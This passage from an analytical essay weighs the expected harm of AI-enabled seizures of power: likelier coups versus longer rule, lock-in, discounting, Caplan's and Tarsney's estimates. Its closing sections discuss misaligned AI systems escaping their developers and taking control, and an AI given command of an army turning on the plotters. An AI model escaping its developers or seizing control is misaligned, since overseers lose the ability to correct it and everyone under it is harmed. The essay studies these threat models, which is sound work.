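The other way to end the foreign danger is to dominate the world. Davidson and colleagues think a major power with superintelligent AI might do this by stopping other countries from developing powerful AI, inventing weapons as important as nuclear weapons were, or growing faster than everyone else for long enough. According to 80,000 Hours, a country trying to outgrow the rest of the world would have to start with more than half of world output, give up gains from trade and keep its technology from spreading. No country now has more than a quarter. If a country with a quarter grew by 13% a year while the others grew by 3%, it would need about 12 years just to reach half, during which its rivals could respond.

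Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* claims that an institution run by AI could last for millions of years, but only under a similar condition. Either most of the world's economic and military powers would have to agree to set it up, or it would need uncontested dominance, which a junta in one medium-sized country would not come close to having. An institution that met this condition could use surveillance to stop anyone from building a rival institution or weapons of mass destruction. Finnveden and his co-authors think it could also survive most natural disasters by storing copies of everything it needed in many places.

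Other states may also choose not to intervene. A war to remove a usurper could kill more people than several years of his rule, and some governments might prefer him to his opponents. Even so, a 0.1% annual chance of foreign overthrow is very low. It amounts to about 10% per century, however much the balance of power changes in that time.

### A likelier seizure or a longer rule

Those who think AI matters most at the moment of seizure point to established democracies, where the chance of a seizure starts out very low. To use invented numbers, if AI raised that chance from 0.1% to 5%, expected harm would increase 50-fold. That is more than the roughly 12-fold increase from lengthening the average rule from about 8 years to 100, but less than the roughly 120-fold increase from lengthening it to 1,000.

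Multiplying the chance of seizure by the average rule gives the expected years under a usurper:

| Chance of seizure | Average rule of about 8 years | Average rule of 100 years | Average rule of 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 days | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| 5% | 5 months | 5 years | 50 years |

More than 48 of the 50 years in the bottom right corner appear only if seizure becomes likelier and rule also lasts longer. The likelier seizure alone would raise the expected time from three days to five months, and the longer rule alone would raise it to one year. It therefore makes little sense to credit those 48 years to either change. AI that provided a loyal robot army might well cause both changes.

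The table also quantifies the gateway argument that prevention matters most before the seizure. Lowering the chance of seizure by one percentage point cuts expected rule by about a month if usurpers rule for eight years, but by ten years if they rule for 1,000. Someone who believes that AI will greatly lengthen rule therefore has a strong reason to work on preventing coups.

### Rare reigns that last for millennia

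We don't know how long an AI-assisted ruler would last, and this uncertainty can matter more than the best guess. Suppose a new ruler has a 95% chance of lasting 10 years and a 5% chance of lasting 10,000. The expected length of the reign is about 510 years, and 500 of those come from the 5% chance. Even if the chance of the long reign were only about one in 1,000, it would add as many expected years as the short one.

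The harm formula uses the average length of rule. With the same 95% and 5% weights, reigns that average 10 and 10,000 years give an average of about 510 years. Their yearly hazards are 10% and 0.01%, which average 9.5%. That average is correct, but it seems to imply a rule of about ten and a half years, so relying on it can hide how much the long reigns add.

This reasoning gives the best support for the view that AI changes keeping power more than taking it. Past rulers had almost no chance of lasting 10,000 years, so if AI created even a small chance, that would be a large change. But it can also make almost any tiny chance look decisive. If a regime would probably last ten years but had a one-in-10,000 chance of lasting a million, that chance would add 100 expected years, over ten times as many as the likely outcome contributes.

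Philosophers call reasoning about expected harm "fanatical" when its conclusion depends on a minuscule chance of an enormous outcome. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney finds that on some plausible assumptions, the case for prioritizing the very distant future depends on such chances. A 5% chance is not minuscule, and people insure their houses against much smaller risks. But someone who thinks the chance of a 10,000-year regime is one in a billion can reasonably refuse to let it outweigh everything else.

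### Caplan's estimate

In his 2008 chapter, as he quoted it for Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admitted that the estimate involved guesswork.

His 5% estimate implies a very stable regime. If regimes had a constant 1% chance of ending each year, fewer than one in 20,000 would last a thousand years. Even if a world totalitarian government were certain to emerge, its yearly chance of ending would have to be no more than about 0.3% for the overall chance of a thousand-year regime to reach 5%. If its yearly chance of ending were 0.1%, the chance that such a government emerged would have to be about 14%.

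Caplan's 5% chance of a world government comes to about 0.05% per decade if spread evenly over a thousand years. If that government would rule for a thousand years, each decade's risk adds half a year of expected rule, slightly more than the five months from a 5% chance of an ordinary usurper who rules for eight years. The world government would also rule everyone, not just one country. So someone who thinks the risk in any one decade is tiny may still find that it makes up a large part of the total expected harm.

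But Caplan's estimate is one economist's judgment about an unprecedented event, and he made it without giving AI much thought. The simplified calculation by 80,000 Hours put the chance below 1%. Caplan's warning about world government may be more useful than his number. He argued that fear of other catastrophes could lead countries to unite, and that their union might be the greater threat. Under a world government, a usurper would face no foreign states, the one danger that his machines at home could not remove.

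Caplan also said he had never lost a night's sleep over this, but he was talking about how much people should worry for their own safety. In the same post, he calculated that a one-in-a-million risk to each of seven billion people would have an expected cost of $70 billion, if each life is worth $10 million.

### Discounting and background catastrophes

Over a thousand years of rule, an event unrelated to the ruler, such as a pandemic or nuclear war, could well destroy his regime, along with any free government that might have existed in its place. If such an event has a constant yearly chance, we can add that chance to the hazard rate before calculating how many years to count.

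The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity an even chance of surviving a century, the most pessimistic academic estimate Tarsney knew of. The published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* converts this to about 0.69% a year. It also cites a survey of 19 people at a 2008 workshop on catastrophic risks. Their median estimate was a 19% chance of extinction by 2100, or roughly 0.2% a year.

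We might also discount future harm for a reason that doesn't depend on disaster. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that historical trends no longer apply. After such a change, we could no longer tell whether a policy had made things better or worse. Forecasts from a tournament suggested a lower rate, between 0.05% and 0.7%, but the paper argues that the tournament's questions covered too few kinds of change.

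The table shows how many years of rule still count, on average, at each of these rates.

| Ruler's yearly hazard | No discount | 0.2% a year | 0.69% a year | 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8.3 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| 4% | 25 | 24 | 21 | 17 |
| 1% | 100 | 83 | 59 | 33 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 333 | 127 | 48 |

Discounting hardly changes the value of preventing short reigns, but it removes most of the value of preventing very long ones. At 2% a year, going from the least secure ruler to the most secure multiplies the discounted years of rule by about 7, compared with 120 without discounting. The fifty-fold rise in the chance of seizure then adds much more harm than the longer rule, and it still adds more at 0.2%. The two effects are equal at about 0.14% a year, so a difference in the discount rate too small to matter in most policy debates can change which effect is larger.

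However, the high rates may not apply to a locked-in regime. The 2% figure describes how often a world like ours might change beyond recognition, and such a regime would try to prevent that change. Some of those changes would also be revolts or invasions, which the hazard rate already includes, so adding the full 2% would count them twice.

Once established, a world regime might face a lower risk of catastrophe than we do. 80,000 Hours points out that concentrating power in one country would end the risk of war between great powers, and that fewer people would have access to biological weapons. But the struggle to create such a regime could raise the risk first, because rivals who feared losing everything might take more dangerous gambles.

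Some people would also discount later harm simply because it is later. Discounting at 2% a year would produce the figures in the last column, but it would mean a death in 200 years matters about a fiftieth as much as a death today, which is a moral claim that no forecast can establish.

### Predicting the distant future

Tarsney mainly asks whether we can know how our actions will affect the distant future. He reports that forecasts become less accurate over longer periods, and he knows of no data set of forecasts made more than a century ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell towards chance after about five years, though Tarsney notes that it remained better than chance.

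His model has almost the same structure as the harm formula. It multiplies a change in probability by the value at stake in each year, and discounts the value of later years by the chance that a "nullifying event" has already happened, after which the state of the world no longer depends on the original choice. He applies the model mainly to preventing human extinction, but says it could also describe efforts to improve political institutions.

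For a seizure of power, the usurper's fall would be a nullifying event, and so would a later coup that would have ended the democracy anyway. Tarsney calls the staying power of the alternative outcome "complement persistence", and it is easy to leave out of the harm formula. Suppose a usurper's regime has a 0.1% chance of falling each year, while any free government would have a 0.5% chance each year of falling to someone just as bad and just as secure. The difference between seizure and no seizure then fades at 0.6% a year, so it lasts 167 years on average, compared with 1,000 if only the regime's own chance of falling is counted.

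A 0.5% yearly chance is roughly the 5% per decade used earlier for a world in which AI has made coups easier. So the more likely AI makes seizures of power, the less good stopping one does in the long run, unless the country also gets better at stopping the next. A law about who commands the robots could therefore do much more good than foiling a single plot.

Politics has been hard to predict partly because leaders die and institutions change. Forethought argues that AI could stop both, which would make the future easier to predict. This gives supporters of the lock-in view a good answer to the evidence on forecasting, but we would still have to predict, before the seizure, that this particular regime would become that stable, when most new rulers have lasted only a few years. The uncertainty about the far future therefore becomes uncertainty about the regime's first few decades, which is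 smaller but still large.

### Whether secure rulers do less harm

The formula also counts every year of the usurper's rule as equally harmful. *Stable totalitarianism* says that totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million people in less than 100 years, and that they could do more harm the longer they last. That is an average of over a million deaths a year, but we can't simply multiply it by 1,000 years, because much of the killing happened in a few periods.

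A ruler might also become less cruel once nothing threatened him. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, argues that many bad people do harm to get what they want, and that someone who already led the world and had abundant wealth would have less need to harm anyone. 80,000 Hours adds that AI might make nearly everyone richer than today's richest people, if the rulers allowed it.

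Both give reasons for doubt. People willing to seize power may be unusually vengeful or sadistic, and fanatics may persecute people who pose no threat to them. Stalin and Mao were very secure when their policies starved millions.

Even if a ruler becomes much less harmful over time, most of the harm from a long reign might still come in its later years. Suppose he does 100 units of harm a year for ten years and then 10 units a year for the next 990. He does 1,000 units of harm in the first decade and 9,900 afterwards, so the later years account for about nine-tenths of the total. That would change only if the yearly harm fell almost to zero, or if people ended up better off than they would have been under a free government.

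Yearly harm might fall that far if only killing and torture count as harm. But if losing any say in how one is governed is a serious harm in itself, the yearly figure cannot fall below some minimum, however rich people become.

### Human rule compared with AI takeover

Harm per year depends on what would have happened otherwise, and free government may not be the only alternative, since misaligned AI systems might take control themselves. Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though he calls his paper a rough research note.

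Davidson argues that developers reward AI systems for being helpful and honest, while evolution often rewarded people for selfishness. A human who seized control of the world would probably be much worse than the average person. An AI system that seized control would have escaped its developers, but it might still have kept some of the values they tried to teach it. He also expects it to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human would.

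He raises serious objections to his own view. We know much more about what people value than about what future AI systems will value. Future systems may also learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success, with only a little training in kindness. Such a system could waste the future on projects that nobody cares about.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter disagreed, recalling that he and several others had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better than AI takeover. Nobody has observed either outcome, so the disagreement is mostly about which analogy to trust.

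How long the rule lasts could affect whether a seizure raises expected harm at all. If a human takeover were a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and reliably prevented one, it would reduce expected harm whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%. But a plotter who relied on AI to seize power would be giving it control of the army while removing the people who could check it. If the AI turned out to be misaligned, the coup would have made its takeover easier.
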